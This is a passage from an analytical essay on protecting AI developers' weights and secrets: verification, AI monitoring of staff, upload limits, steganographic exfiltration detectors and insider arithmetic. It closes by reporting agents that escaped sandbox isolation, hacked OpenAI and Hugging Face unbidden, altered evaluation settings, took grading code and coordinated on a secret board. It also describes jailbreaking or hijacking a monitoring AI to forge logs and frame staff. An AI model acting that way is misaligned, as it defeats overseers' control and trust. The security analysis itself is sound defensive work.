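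Few developers have used the method, because writing the proofs took so much skilled labour. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that the proof took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C, or roughly two lines per person per working day. At that rate, a system of a million lines would take 2,300 person-years. The effort made sense for aircraft or military equipment, but hardly for software that changes every week.

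AI has since written far larger proofs than this within weeks. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days. Anthropic's agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If agents can write software proofs at roughly this pace, a developer could verify the few programs that matter most and redo the proofs whenever the code changes.

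That is an inference from mathematics, where experts had agreed on what the two theorems state long before any AI worked on them. With software, somebody must still decide what to prove, and the proof covers nothing else. A developer might prove that its server never releases the weights without two valid approvals. The proof would not help if both approvers were dishonest, or if a thief could read the same file from a backup that the specification left out. The seL4 team also had to assume that the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) worked correctly. As proofs become easier to produce, most of the remaining effort will probably go into writing complete specifications and checking these assumptions.

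AI can make a program safer without fully proving it correct. CodeMender, for example, can add annotations that make the compiler insert length checks throughout a program. These checks make one common class of memory error much harder to exploit, including in code that no auditor has read closely.

### Attackers have the same tools

Whether all this helps a leader keep its secrets depends on what thieves can do with AI. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software originally written for security testing with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Their agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly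 and cost little to run.

The weaknesses they exploited were all familiar. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also noted that the agents were easy to detect because they were so noisy, though future versions might be quieter. This is reassuring mainly for organisations that face ordinary criminals. A leading AI developer also has to worry about the best state agencies, whose operations are less likely to be noisy or to appear in a public summary of incidents.

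A week later the NCSC sounded more alarmed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved UK AISI's hardest hacking exercise, even though its designers had planted no flaw in it, and that the NCSC urged organisations to install patches within hours. An exercise is easier than a real target in some respects, but the result still looks like a large gain for anyone who has such a model and wants to break in.

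Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers will benefit more than defenders for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out the reasoning. An attack either works or fails, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from. Defenders have no such signal, because a quiet week may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, since an attacker who fails can try again, but a faulty patch may shut down the company's own network. A person therefore has to weigh each change and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

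In its annual review, published in November, the agency expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders in the longer term, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The review says defenders own their systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, but will have to invest to realise this advantage. The two positions are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders catch up later. Something similar happened in the 2000s, when tools that automated parts of hacking became widely available. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, says that serious defenders adopted these tools too, and argues that disruption is greatest before defenders adapt.

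### What is different about a leading AI developer

The NCSC's warnings concern whole economies, where thousands of organisations run old software and are slow to update it. A leading developer trying to protect its weights and research has a much narrower task. The code that matters most controls who can read the weights, who holds the encryption keys and what may leave the building. The developer can keep this code small, write it from scratch, audit it every day and perhaps verify it formally.

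A developer can also keep its code private. Its own AI can then read every line, while a thief's AI has to probe from outside or steal the code first. This advantage is limited because developers also build on open-source components, which both sides can read. Anthropic has committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts in future, which lets it look for flaws before relying on the package.

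A leader's biggest advantage may be that it has its strongest model before anyone else. One generation can make a large difference. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in seven of ten. UK AISI estimates that the open-weight models of 2026 are four to seven months behind in hacking. During those months, a leader can look for flaws that a follower's AI can't yet find. It only needs to fix those that the next model available to thieves would discover. This seems achievable for a company fixing its own code, since serious flaws in open-source projects took two weeks on average to patch once maintainers got to them.

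The leader can easily lose its head start. If it sells its best model, attackers can use that model too, unless the safeguards hold and resellers can't get access. If a thief obtains the weights, the head start ends at once. A capable attacker also doesn't need the very best model. Cybersecurity Dive points out that the systems from DARPA's contest are open source and much cheaper to run than the leading commercial models. A state agency can also draw on experienced hackers and flaws it has kept secret.

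Even a perfect audit of the leader's own code would leave other ways in, and a thief needs only one. Processors, network equipment and cloud services come from suppliers who may not share their code, and old equipment may no longer receive patches. The theft from the training-data supplier Mercor, for example, happened outside the AI developers' networks. Some intrusions also need no flaw in the code, because a login system that has been proven to work correctly still lets in someone with a valid password. During the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most did so by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

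These dependencies help explain why forecasters who expect very capable AI still expect security to take time. Dean assumed that, with help from superhuman AI hackers and a government treating the matter as a top priority, a developer would need about 12 months to raise the protection of its weights from RAND's level 3 to level 5. In such a scenario, the developer could repair software in days but would need longer to replace hardware, move equipment and change suppliers.

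Automated auditing probably favours a leader defending a few systems that it controls completely, provided it applies the fixes quickly and keeps its head start. It is much less likely to favour the defenders of software in general in the next year or two. That wider problem also affects the leader, because its staff use ordinary phones, browsers and office software, and a thief who reads a researcher's messages may not need to steal the weights.

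### Secrets that are not in the code

Better code can prevent only the leaks that come through faulty software. If the leak rate were 0.10 and a quarter of leaks came through software flaws, perfect software would lower the rate to 0.075. Nobody knows the true share, but the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about algorithmic insights worried more about people than about software.

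Fixing software flaws would not prevent every leak. A thorough audit might have kept the hacker out of OpenAI's messaging systems in 2023, depending on how the hacker got in. It would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who took Google's files while he worked there. His access was legitimate, and the software may have worked exactly as specified. A patch also can't stop a researcher from remembering a training method and taking it to a rival.

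## Can AI watch networks and staff closely enough to stop leaks?

To stop an insider like Linwei Ding, a company has to watch what its staff do with the files they are allowed to open. Companies rarely watch that closely, mainly because it takes so much labour to read the logs, decide which odd events matter and find out what caused them. AI could do most of this work, although many leaks never pass through a computer network.

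### Security policies that need too many people

*Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (Shlegeris, 2024), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that when developers most need security, they will also have powerful AI to help provide it. Others had already expected AI to repair software, but this post considers policies that would improve security and that companies can't adopt, either because they take too much labour or because the people carrying them out would need to be watched too. It focuses on insiders, since most outside attackers start by impersonating one, and proposes four strategies.

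The simplest approach is to have AI review every action. Suppose an engineer types a command that copies part of a model's weights to an unfamiliar machine. Before the computer runs it, an AI model reads the command and its context. If the command looks very suspicious, the AI blocks it and alerts a colleague. If it looks only slightly odd, the AI lets it run and flags it for later review without telling the engineer. A company can ask a second person to approve its most dangerous commands, but it can't afford to pay people to check every command.

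A skilled insider might still write a malicious command that looks harmless. The next strategy, which Shlegeris calls trust displacement, makes this harder by having the AI do the task itself. An administrator who wants more storage on a server would ask for it in plain English, and the AI would write and run the commands. Hiding an attack in a request for another terabyte of storage is difficult. The administrator also no longer needs a password that gives access to the whole server.

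AI could also manage much narrower permissions. Security engineers try to let each person and program do only what the work requires, but writing the rules is tedious. With SELinux, which controls what programs on a Linux computer may do, an engineer might write 100 lines of rules for one script, run the script, see what fails and try again. According to Shlegeris, hardly anyone outside the military bothers. An AI could write the rules quickly, and could also withdraw permissions that people no longer need. Jasmine Wang, a former programme manager at OpenAI, says the company gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting work and didn't remove it when she asked (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

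The fourth strategy is to investigate every alert. Security software might flag a server for sending far more data than usual at three in the morning. Somebody then has to identify the program responsible, read its code and check who started it. This may take a person hours, so a busy team has to choose which alerts to pursue. An AI could pursue them all, and might find that this one came from a scheduled backup.

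Shlegeris was very unsure how much these strategies would reduce overall risk, but thought they could make it drastically harder for insiders to take large amounts of data. The argument depends on the AI not trying to cause a leak itself, which is harder to take for granted after the misconduct of AI agents in 2026.

### Rare thefts and frequent false alarms

A company that logs everything must find very few malicious actions among a great many innocent ones. Suppose its staff and programs perform a million logged actions a day, and one action a month is malicious. At ten seconds per action, checking them all would take about 350 people working eight-hour shifts every day. An AI model could check every action, but if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the innocent ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or 30,000 for each malicious action.

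The chance that any given alert is real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of actions that are malicious, d is the share of malicious actions that the AI catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With p at 1 in 30 million, d at 90% and f at 0.1%, about 1 alert in 33,000 is real. At ten minutes per alert, the company would need 21 full-time investigators every day. They would find nothing on almost every day they worked, and would probably stop looking carefully.

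A second AI review cuts the alerts to a number people can handle. Suppose another model investigates each alert, clears 99% of the false ones and confirms 90% of the real ones. People then receive ten alerts a day, which take an hour and forty minutes to check, and about 1 in 370 is real. But the share of thefts caught falls from 90% to 81%, because both models now have to flag a theft before it reaches a person.

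This improvement depends on the second review having new information. A copy of the first model reading the same log entry will tend to repeat the first model's mistake. If the second review clears only half of the false alarms, people still have to deal with 500 a day. A proper investigation would involve looking up the engineer's current project, reading the program that moved the data and checking whether a colleague had asked for it. Most of the labour is in this step, so reducing the cost of investigation may matter more than reducing the cost of detection.

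If a company of 1,000 people blocked every flagged action, it would interrupt each person about once a day. Blocking only the most suspicious actions and quietly reviewing the others avoids most of this disruption, but an insider may finish copying a short document before anyone reads the alert.

### Why data limits protect weights better than ideas

A developer can also protect weights more crudely, by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold them. The limit works without anyone judging whether an action looks suspicious.

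Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, illustrated the idea with an imaginary future model that has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth. The developer compresses this output by placing a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the secure data centre. The weaker model predicts what the strong one will write, so the data centre needs to send out only the corrections. If that takes 0.1 bits per token, all eight billion books come to 10 terabytes. With uploads capped at that amount, a thief who controlled every server could still take only a tenth of the weights.

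The figure of 0.1 bits was optimistic. A small experiment got below 1 bit per token, and at 1 bit the books would take up as much space as the weights. Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that thieves couldn't take the weights without breaching the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind, among more than 100 security controls introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. When unusual traffic suggests that someone is removing weights, its security systems can block the flow. The company expected to lower the limits until even a thief with extensive control of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. It said it still had to improve its defences against sophisticated insiders.

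In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) recommend hardware that caps the flow of outgoing data, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices a theft. They don't specify an exact cap, and they warn that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

An algorithmic insight does not meet that condition. In Greenblatt's example, the 10-terabyte limit would protect the weights, but it would also let through ten billion one-kilobyte secrets. No developer could set the limit low enough to stop a kilobyte and still answer its customers.

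A thief can also hide data inside the model's ordinary answers. When two tokens fit about equally well, a compromised server can choose one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which a trusted server reruns the same prompt with the same random numbers and checks whether it gets the same tokens. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, they estimate that the check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

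In a race, that delay could remove most of the theft's value. Followers are roughly four to eight months behind, so after 200 days the thief might have a model that a follower could nearly match on its own. But thieves can shorten the delay by compressing the weights. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found that they could shrink weights by up to 16 times with little loss, which would cut 200 days to about 12.

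Checking answers also produces false alarms, because tiny numerical differences between computers sometimes change a token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one such innocent mismatch in 41% to 87% of responses, depending on the model. They also tested a simple alarm, based on Rinberg and colleagues' classification of tokens, that sounded at the first token classified as dangerous. In a test with a basic attack, it sounded in every innocent series of 250 responses and missed every series that contained hidden data.

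Their solution was to add up weak evidence over many responses. A score starts at 1, and after each response the detector multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often innocent responses contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a response with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other response halves it. In innocent traffic the average multiplier is 1 (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), so the score doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The real detector averaged seven such scores and adjusted λ as it went. It caught the basic attack in all 1,000 simulated series for each of four models, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms.

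A developer could keep a similar score for each employee. Opening one document outside a researcher's project is weak evidence of a leak, but doing so every day for a month is stronger evidence. The mathematical guarantee would be weaker for people, because it requires innocent behaviour to stay as it was when the developer measured it. A researcher who moves to a new project, for example, has good reasons to open many unfamiliar files.

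The detector also did poorly against small, careful leaks. A better-informed attacker who could reconstruct the server's random choices hid data only where innocent mismatches were common. On one of the four models, this attacker went undetected for all 250 responses while sending about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief would need about 260 trillion tokens to send a terabyte of weights, but only about 260,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, to send a kilobyte. Network monitoring also can't catch a researcher who explains a method in person.

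### Tracing leaks after the fact

A developer that can't stop a small secret from leaking may still be able to find out who leaked it. In February 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI uses AI for this, citing one person familiar with the practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relayed the account. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The system looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

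It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, how often the system has pointed to innocent people, or whether fear of it has made staff more careful. The system produces a list of people who could have leaked something. If 200 employees could read a document, the list has 200 names, and the person who talked to a journalist may have heard the news in a corridor without ever opening the document.

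The method also works better against leaks to the press than leaks to rivals. The security team can search for the text a newspaper prints, but it has no such text when a competitor uses a stolen training technique.

Companies can trace leaks more precisely with an old trick called a "canary trap", which is among the level 4 measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. The company gives different people or teams slightly different versions of a sensitive document, so if one turns up outside, it knows where that version came from. Writing hundreds of believable versions used to be laborious, but AI could produce one for each reader. The changes would have to be harmless, because a researcher who relied on a deliberately wrong setting could waste an expensive training run. A leaker who passes on only the general idea would also leave out the details that identify the copy.

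### What could go wrong with the watching

An AI can review only what a company records, and recording everything is difficult. One reader who replied to Shlegeris pointed out that many organisations don't log their computers' lookups of internet addresses because there are so many. Monitoring tools on staff computers also skip some events to avoid slowing the machines down. An insider who knows that the company watches one command line can work in another program. These are good reasons to expect gaps, but a developer can keep its most valuable files on a small number of machines and record everything that happens there. Trust displacement also helps, because the company has fewer routes to watch when staff can't run commands directly.

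The same reader thought that much of security depends on culture. To restrict permissions properly, a company has to work out how people could do their jobs with less access, and people dislike changing how they work, especially if it adds steps. At a company in a hurry, they may threaten to join a competitor if they see the new rules as "security theatre". This is a serious problem for a leading developer trying to keep secrets, because researchers who leave take some of those secrets with them.

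The reader also suggested addressing the cultural problem by making the secure way of working the easier one. If an AI can change a server's settings faster and more reliably than an engineer, the engineer has a reason to give up direct access. This should keep some impatient staff from leaving, but it won't satisfy those who object to an AI reading their messages, because that surveillance doesn't make anyone's work easier. They would have less reason to leave if competitors watched their own staff as closely. The law may also limit monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether monitoring staff is feasible in states that heavily restrict it.

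An insider might also deceive the watching AI by putting text in a file or command that gets it to ignore its instructions, a technique known as jailbreaking. Shlegeris replied that an insider gets few chances to practise, since the company may catch and dismiss them after one failed attempt. But spies can rehearse on public models at home, so this limit works best if the watching model differs from any they can buy. The developer can also hide the suspect's writing from the investigating AI. To examine unusual network traffic, for example, the AI may need only the times, destinations and volumes.

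Some readers doubted that the models of 2024 were capable enough to monitor networks and staff. One expected them to break things constantly even when nobody was trying to fool them. Another thought GPT-4 was already somewhat useful for spotting suspicious actions. Models have since improved so much that their competence is now a smaller worry than their trustworthiness.

The most troubling reply concerned an intruder who gains control of the AI that monitors staff and networks. Such a system can read everything, block people's actions and accuse them of wrongdoing. An intruder could use it to delete warnings, forge logs and hide for months. If an employee came close to discovering the intrusion, the intruder could use the system to fake an email that made the employee look like a leaker, and managers would probably believe the security system. The reader also pointed out that testing a security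 design is much harder than testing a new model's abilities, because the design has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The reader accepted that engineers might solve these problems eventually, after many failures. A developer can already let the watching AI read logs but never change them, and require people to check the original records before they punish anyone. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include another useful safeguard, which is to write the company's most important security logs to storage that nobody can overwrite. A second model from a different developer could check the first, though this would give one more system access to the secrets. These precautions limit what an intruder could do with the watching AI, but they don't ensure that it notices everything. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in the system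 OpenAI had used to monitor its own AI agents.

### Leakers and whistleblowers

Software that finds an employee who sold a training method can also find one who told a regulator about a safety problem, because in both cases confidential information leaves the company without its permission. One of Shlegeris's readers found the prospect of nearly constant AI surveillance "terrifying" for domestic life, but thought it might be useful where the stakes were high. This surveillance would monitor the people best placed to warn outsiders of danger if an AI developer used it on its staff.

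A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of disclosure, even without AI surveillance. In October 2026 news emerged that the company had dismissed Wang and two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit a security incident. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. In a joint letter, the three said communications about their dismissals were making current employees "afraid to speak".

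OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right. But if the letter describes the mood among staff accurately, the company has a security problem as well as a problem of openness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection in their level 2 measures so that staff can report security failures and abuses by insiders without fear of reprisal. An employee who expects the company to treat any sensitive message as a leak may not report a colleague who is copying files, or a manager who is misusing the surveillance system. The company would then lose warnings that its AI can't replace, such as a remark overheard at lunch.

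A developer could reduce this harm by giving staff channels to regulators and approved evaluators that its surveillance system can't read. It could also log every search of staff messages and have someone outside the security team review the logs. A spy might misuse the protected channels, but the developer could reduce that risk by limiting who receives the messages and how much data each one can carry. However, a size limit that allows a one-page warning about a dangerous model would also allow the recipe for building it, which can fit on a page.

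## How far can AI reduce the number of people who know the secrets?

A researcher who has learned a training method can describe it to someone else, however closely the developer watches its networks. The surest protection is for fewer people to learn the method. Until recently that was impractical, because people had to understand a method to apply it. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could change this by applying methods in people's place.

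Suppose a researcher thinks of a better way to filter training data. One engineer writes the filter, others adapt it to the company's computers, and others train test models and compare the results. By the time the filter is used to train a new model, several dozen people may know how it works. If AI agents did everything between the idea and the decision to use it, the researcher would need to tell only whoever makes that decision.

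Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with failing experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), attendance fell during the year as researchers took their problems to coding agents instead, and one team stopped holding sessions. With fewer of these conversations, techniques have fewer chances to spread between teams, although the agents now need the information that colleagues used to provide.

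### A forecast of 100 insiders

In April 2025, Dean forecast how many employees of the leading American developer would have "privileged access", meaning permission to see more than a tenth of the 20 most useful kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees had this access in 2024 and forecast that about 2,000 would have it through 2026. The number would drop to 200 during 2027, and to about 100 by the end of that year. In the forecast scenario, China steals a model's weights in early 2027, which alarms the American government. By then AI does so much of the research that the developer can dismiss people or cut them off from its newest methods.

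Dean also estimated what share of insiders would secretly work for the other side, as spies or under coercion (both are called spies here). The estimate starts at 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, and rises to 1% in 2026 as intelligence agencies take more interest in AI. After that, Dean assumed that harder recruiting by the rival and stricter control by the developer would roughly cancel out.

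As in Nevo's example of 50 employees, if each of n insiders is independently a spy with probability p, the chance of at least one spy is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| People with access | Expected spies (p = 0.5%) | Chance of at least one (p = 0.5%) | Chance of at least one (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
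| 10 | 0.05 | 5% | 10% |

The first cuts in the number of insiders achieve very little. A developer that went from 2,000 insiders to 1,000 would still almost certainly have a spy, and one spy may be enough, because each insider can see more than two kilobytes of the most useful information and Dean's threshold for theft is one kilobyte. The developer has a good chance of having no spy only if it cuts the group to a few dozen people.

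The forecast is also more optimistic than this arithmetic. Dean expects the last spy to lose access in August 2027, as the developer cuts the number of insiders from 200 to 100, but a group of 100 would still have a 39% to 63% chance of containing a spy. The developer would need good vetting or luck as well as fewer insiders. Security professionals Dean polled leaned towards thinking a spy was plausible even among 200 heavily scrutinised employees. After the cut to 100, Dean expects about three to six more months of work before the secrets reach level 5 in 2028.

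The 0.5% rate is a weak basis for any of these figures. It comes from one wartime project, and historians can count only the spies who were discovered.

### When insiders are not independent

The formula assumes that each insider becomes a spy independently of the others. Real spies may come in clusters, because a spy can recommend friends for jobs, or a foreign government can threaten the relatives of several employees at once. Suppose that 1,000 insiders form 100 groups of ten, and that a rival has a 0.5% chance of recruiting everyone in each group and otherwise recruits nobody in it. The expected number of spies is still five, but a developer with any spies now has at least ten, and the chance of having any falls to 39%.

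A smaller staff may also change p, each person's chance of being a spy. A developer choosing which 100 people to keep would presumably choose those it trusts most, which should lower p. A rival would respond by concentrating its money and agents on those 100, which would raise it. If cutting the staff from 1,000 to 100 raised p from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of at least one spy would stay at about 99%. Dean assumes that the developer's selection and the rival's concentration cancel out, which is as reasonable as any other assumption.

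Compartmentalisation also helps, by limiting what each spy can learn. If 100 insiders each have a 0.5% chance of being a spy and all of them know everything, the developer has a 39% chance of losing all its secrets. If it instead divides them into ten compartments of ten people, each holding a tenth of the secrets, the chance of a spy somewhere is still 39%, but the chance of one in any given compartment is only 5%. On average, the developer then loses 5% of its secrets instead of 39%, the same average loss as if it had cut the staff to ten.

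Secrets rarely divide so evenly. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to fit in one compartment, and a spy there would take most of what mattered. Some people also have to see across compartments to decide how the pieces fit together in the next model, and a rival would try hardest to recruit them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat reducing the number of people with complete knowledge as a separate goal from reducing the number of places where an insight is stored.

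### How much of the research AI does now

Dean's drop to 200 insiders depends on AI doing most of the research. By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work, but people were still closely involved. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes, researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

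People still have to be involved because the agents are much better at some jobs than at others. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If a project consisted of five tasks and agents had an independent 46% chance of completing each, they would finish the project unaided only about 2% of the time. Agents can try again after a failure, so the real figure is probably higher, but a person would still have to step in on most projects.

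OpenAI's September figures are similar. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. These jobs require the broadest knowledge of a company's methods, so the people who know the most are likely to be the last that AI replaces.

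Even the staff cuts that enthusiastic users of agents would accept are too small to make a spy unlikely. OpenAI reported a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in return for three months of access to the best agents. At Dean's lower rate, a developer that made the same cut, from 1,000 insiders to 600, would still have a 95% chance of having a spy among them.

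Anthropic's measure covers all of its research and development, not only the delegated tasks. According to a Chinese news report on the results, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and had its AI model, Claude, investigate how people did them. A separate copy of Claude then rated how far AI had taken over each kind of task. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. In August 2026 it led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and it did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Since Claude supplied the ratings, the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share.

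None of these measures shows how many people know the methods. An engineer who now reviews an agent's training program instead of writing one still learns how it works. Automation could spread secrets more widely at first, because each researcher can run more experiments and learn more from them. The number of insiders falls only if the developer also stops showing people the results, which it can do only when it trusts the agents' work without human review.

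Human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company has sketched a future in which 100 people, the size of Dean's smallest group, do the work of 10,000 or more. But each of them would have to either oversee a hundred times as much research as a person does now or leave most of it unread. Mistakes in AI research can also be hard to spot. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematical manuscripts it had released the day before, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A developer with very few insiders would have fewer people to notice such errors, and it couldn't ask outsiders to look.

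Outsiders who inspect a developer's work also learn some of its secrets. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving on well-defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI probably explained most of the increase. The published assessment leaves out most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers, but the evaluators still know what it was. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access that its own risk teams have. This would make the company more accountable, but it would also add to the number of people a rival could approach.

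Dean expected AI research to be close to fully automated during 2027. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it may miss that target. If people are still needed until then, a drop to 200 insiders in 2027 would have to come mostly from compartmentalisation, which would slow the developer down.

### What former insiders still know

A developer that cuts its insiders from 2,000 to 200 creates 1,800 former insiders, who lose access to new methods but remember the old ones. Those who lose their jobs may look for work at a rival. Dean expects a mixture of dismissals and tighter restrictions on the staff who stay. Restrictions seem safer, because a researcher moved to less sensitive work has less reason to join a competitor than one who was dismissed.

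The secrets people know lose value as methods improve. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. If that pace continues, the methods a researcher remembers will need twice as much computing power as the leader's newest ones after eight months, and eight times as much after two years.

The value of those methods to a follower, though, depends on how far behind its own methods are. Suppose they are seven months behind the leader's. A researcher who moves there immediately could bring up to seven months of progress. After a four-month wait, the follower will have discovered some of this itself, and the researcher could bring only three months of progress. After seven months, the researcher may have little left to share. This is only an average, and a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running probably stays useful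 for longer than any specific method.

By slowing followers down, secrecy can keep former employees' knowledge useful for longer, which gives followers more reason to hire them. If the leader closed its other leaks and the follower slowed to half its former pace, the follower would make only two months' worth of progress during a four-month wait, and the same researcher would still bring five months' worth.

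Still, each former insider can help a rival only once, reducing the capability gap, G, by a fixed amount, whereas a spy who keeps their access can report every month. A large cut in staff may therefore hurt the leader at first and help it later. The early harm would be worse if the race were also closest in those first few months.

### What compartmentalisation costs the leader

Restricting what people know slows down the people who remain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that securing insights will hurt productivity more than securing weights, because protecting conversations and documents interferes with more of the working day. The gap formula gives a limit on how much speed a leader should give up.

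Open-weight models trail the leader by 8 points on Epoch AI's index, so a leak rate of 0.05 gives the followers 0.4 points a month from spillovers. The leader gains 1.17 points a month. Stopping every leak would benefit it only if doing so slowed it by less than 0.4 points a month, or about a third of its speed. Compartmentalisation stops only some leaks. If insiders accounted for a quarter of spillovers, the limit would be 0.1 points a month, or about 9% of the leader's speed.

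A 9% slowdown doesn't seem hard to reach when engineers have to wait for permission to ask each other questions. The limit rises with the gap, because a follower that is further behind has more to learn from each leak. With a gap of 16 points, it would be about 17%. Strict compartmentalisation therefore makes more sense for a leader that is far ahead, even though a leader with close rivals has more reason to worry about them.

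AI might reduce the work of compartmentalisation. At level 5 in RAND's example, several people have to deal with Dr Chen's question about the secret recipe. An AI system with access to both projects could instead test her data with the recipe and tell her only which mixture worked best. Nobody would have to write a sanitised summary, and neither team would see the other's methods. She could still work out parts of the recipe by asking enough questions, so the system would have to limit what she could ask. It would also need access to everything the company was hiding from her.

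### AI agents as insiders

When AI agents take over research, fewer people need to know the secrets, but the agents need the code, the results and often the plans. An agent may now learn a secret before any person does. OpenAI's staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Agents can spread secrets just by doing what their users ask. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn, for example, that coding assistants may carry techniques between projects. If 2,000 employees can question an agent that has read everything, the developer may still have 2,000 insiders, even if only a few people are permitted to read the files themselves. To prevent this, the developer has to compartmentalise the agents too, giving each one only the files its user may see.

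Agents can also seek information they weren't meant to have. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. *AI #195* by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

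Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes an outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research of the events from 7 to 13 July, which focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. No foreign agency had bribed or threatened them. The incident is therefore poor evidence that agents would sell secrets to a rival, but good evidence that they can get information their developer has tried to keep from them and reach systems outside the company.

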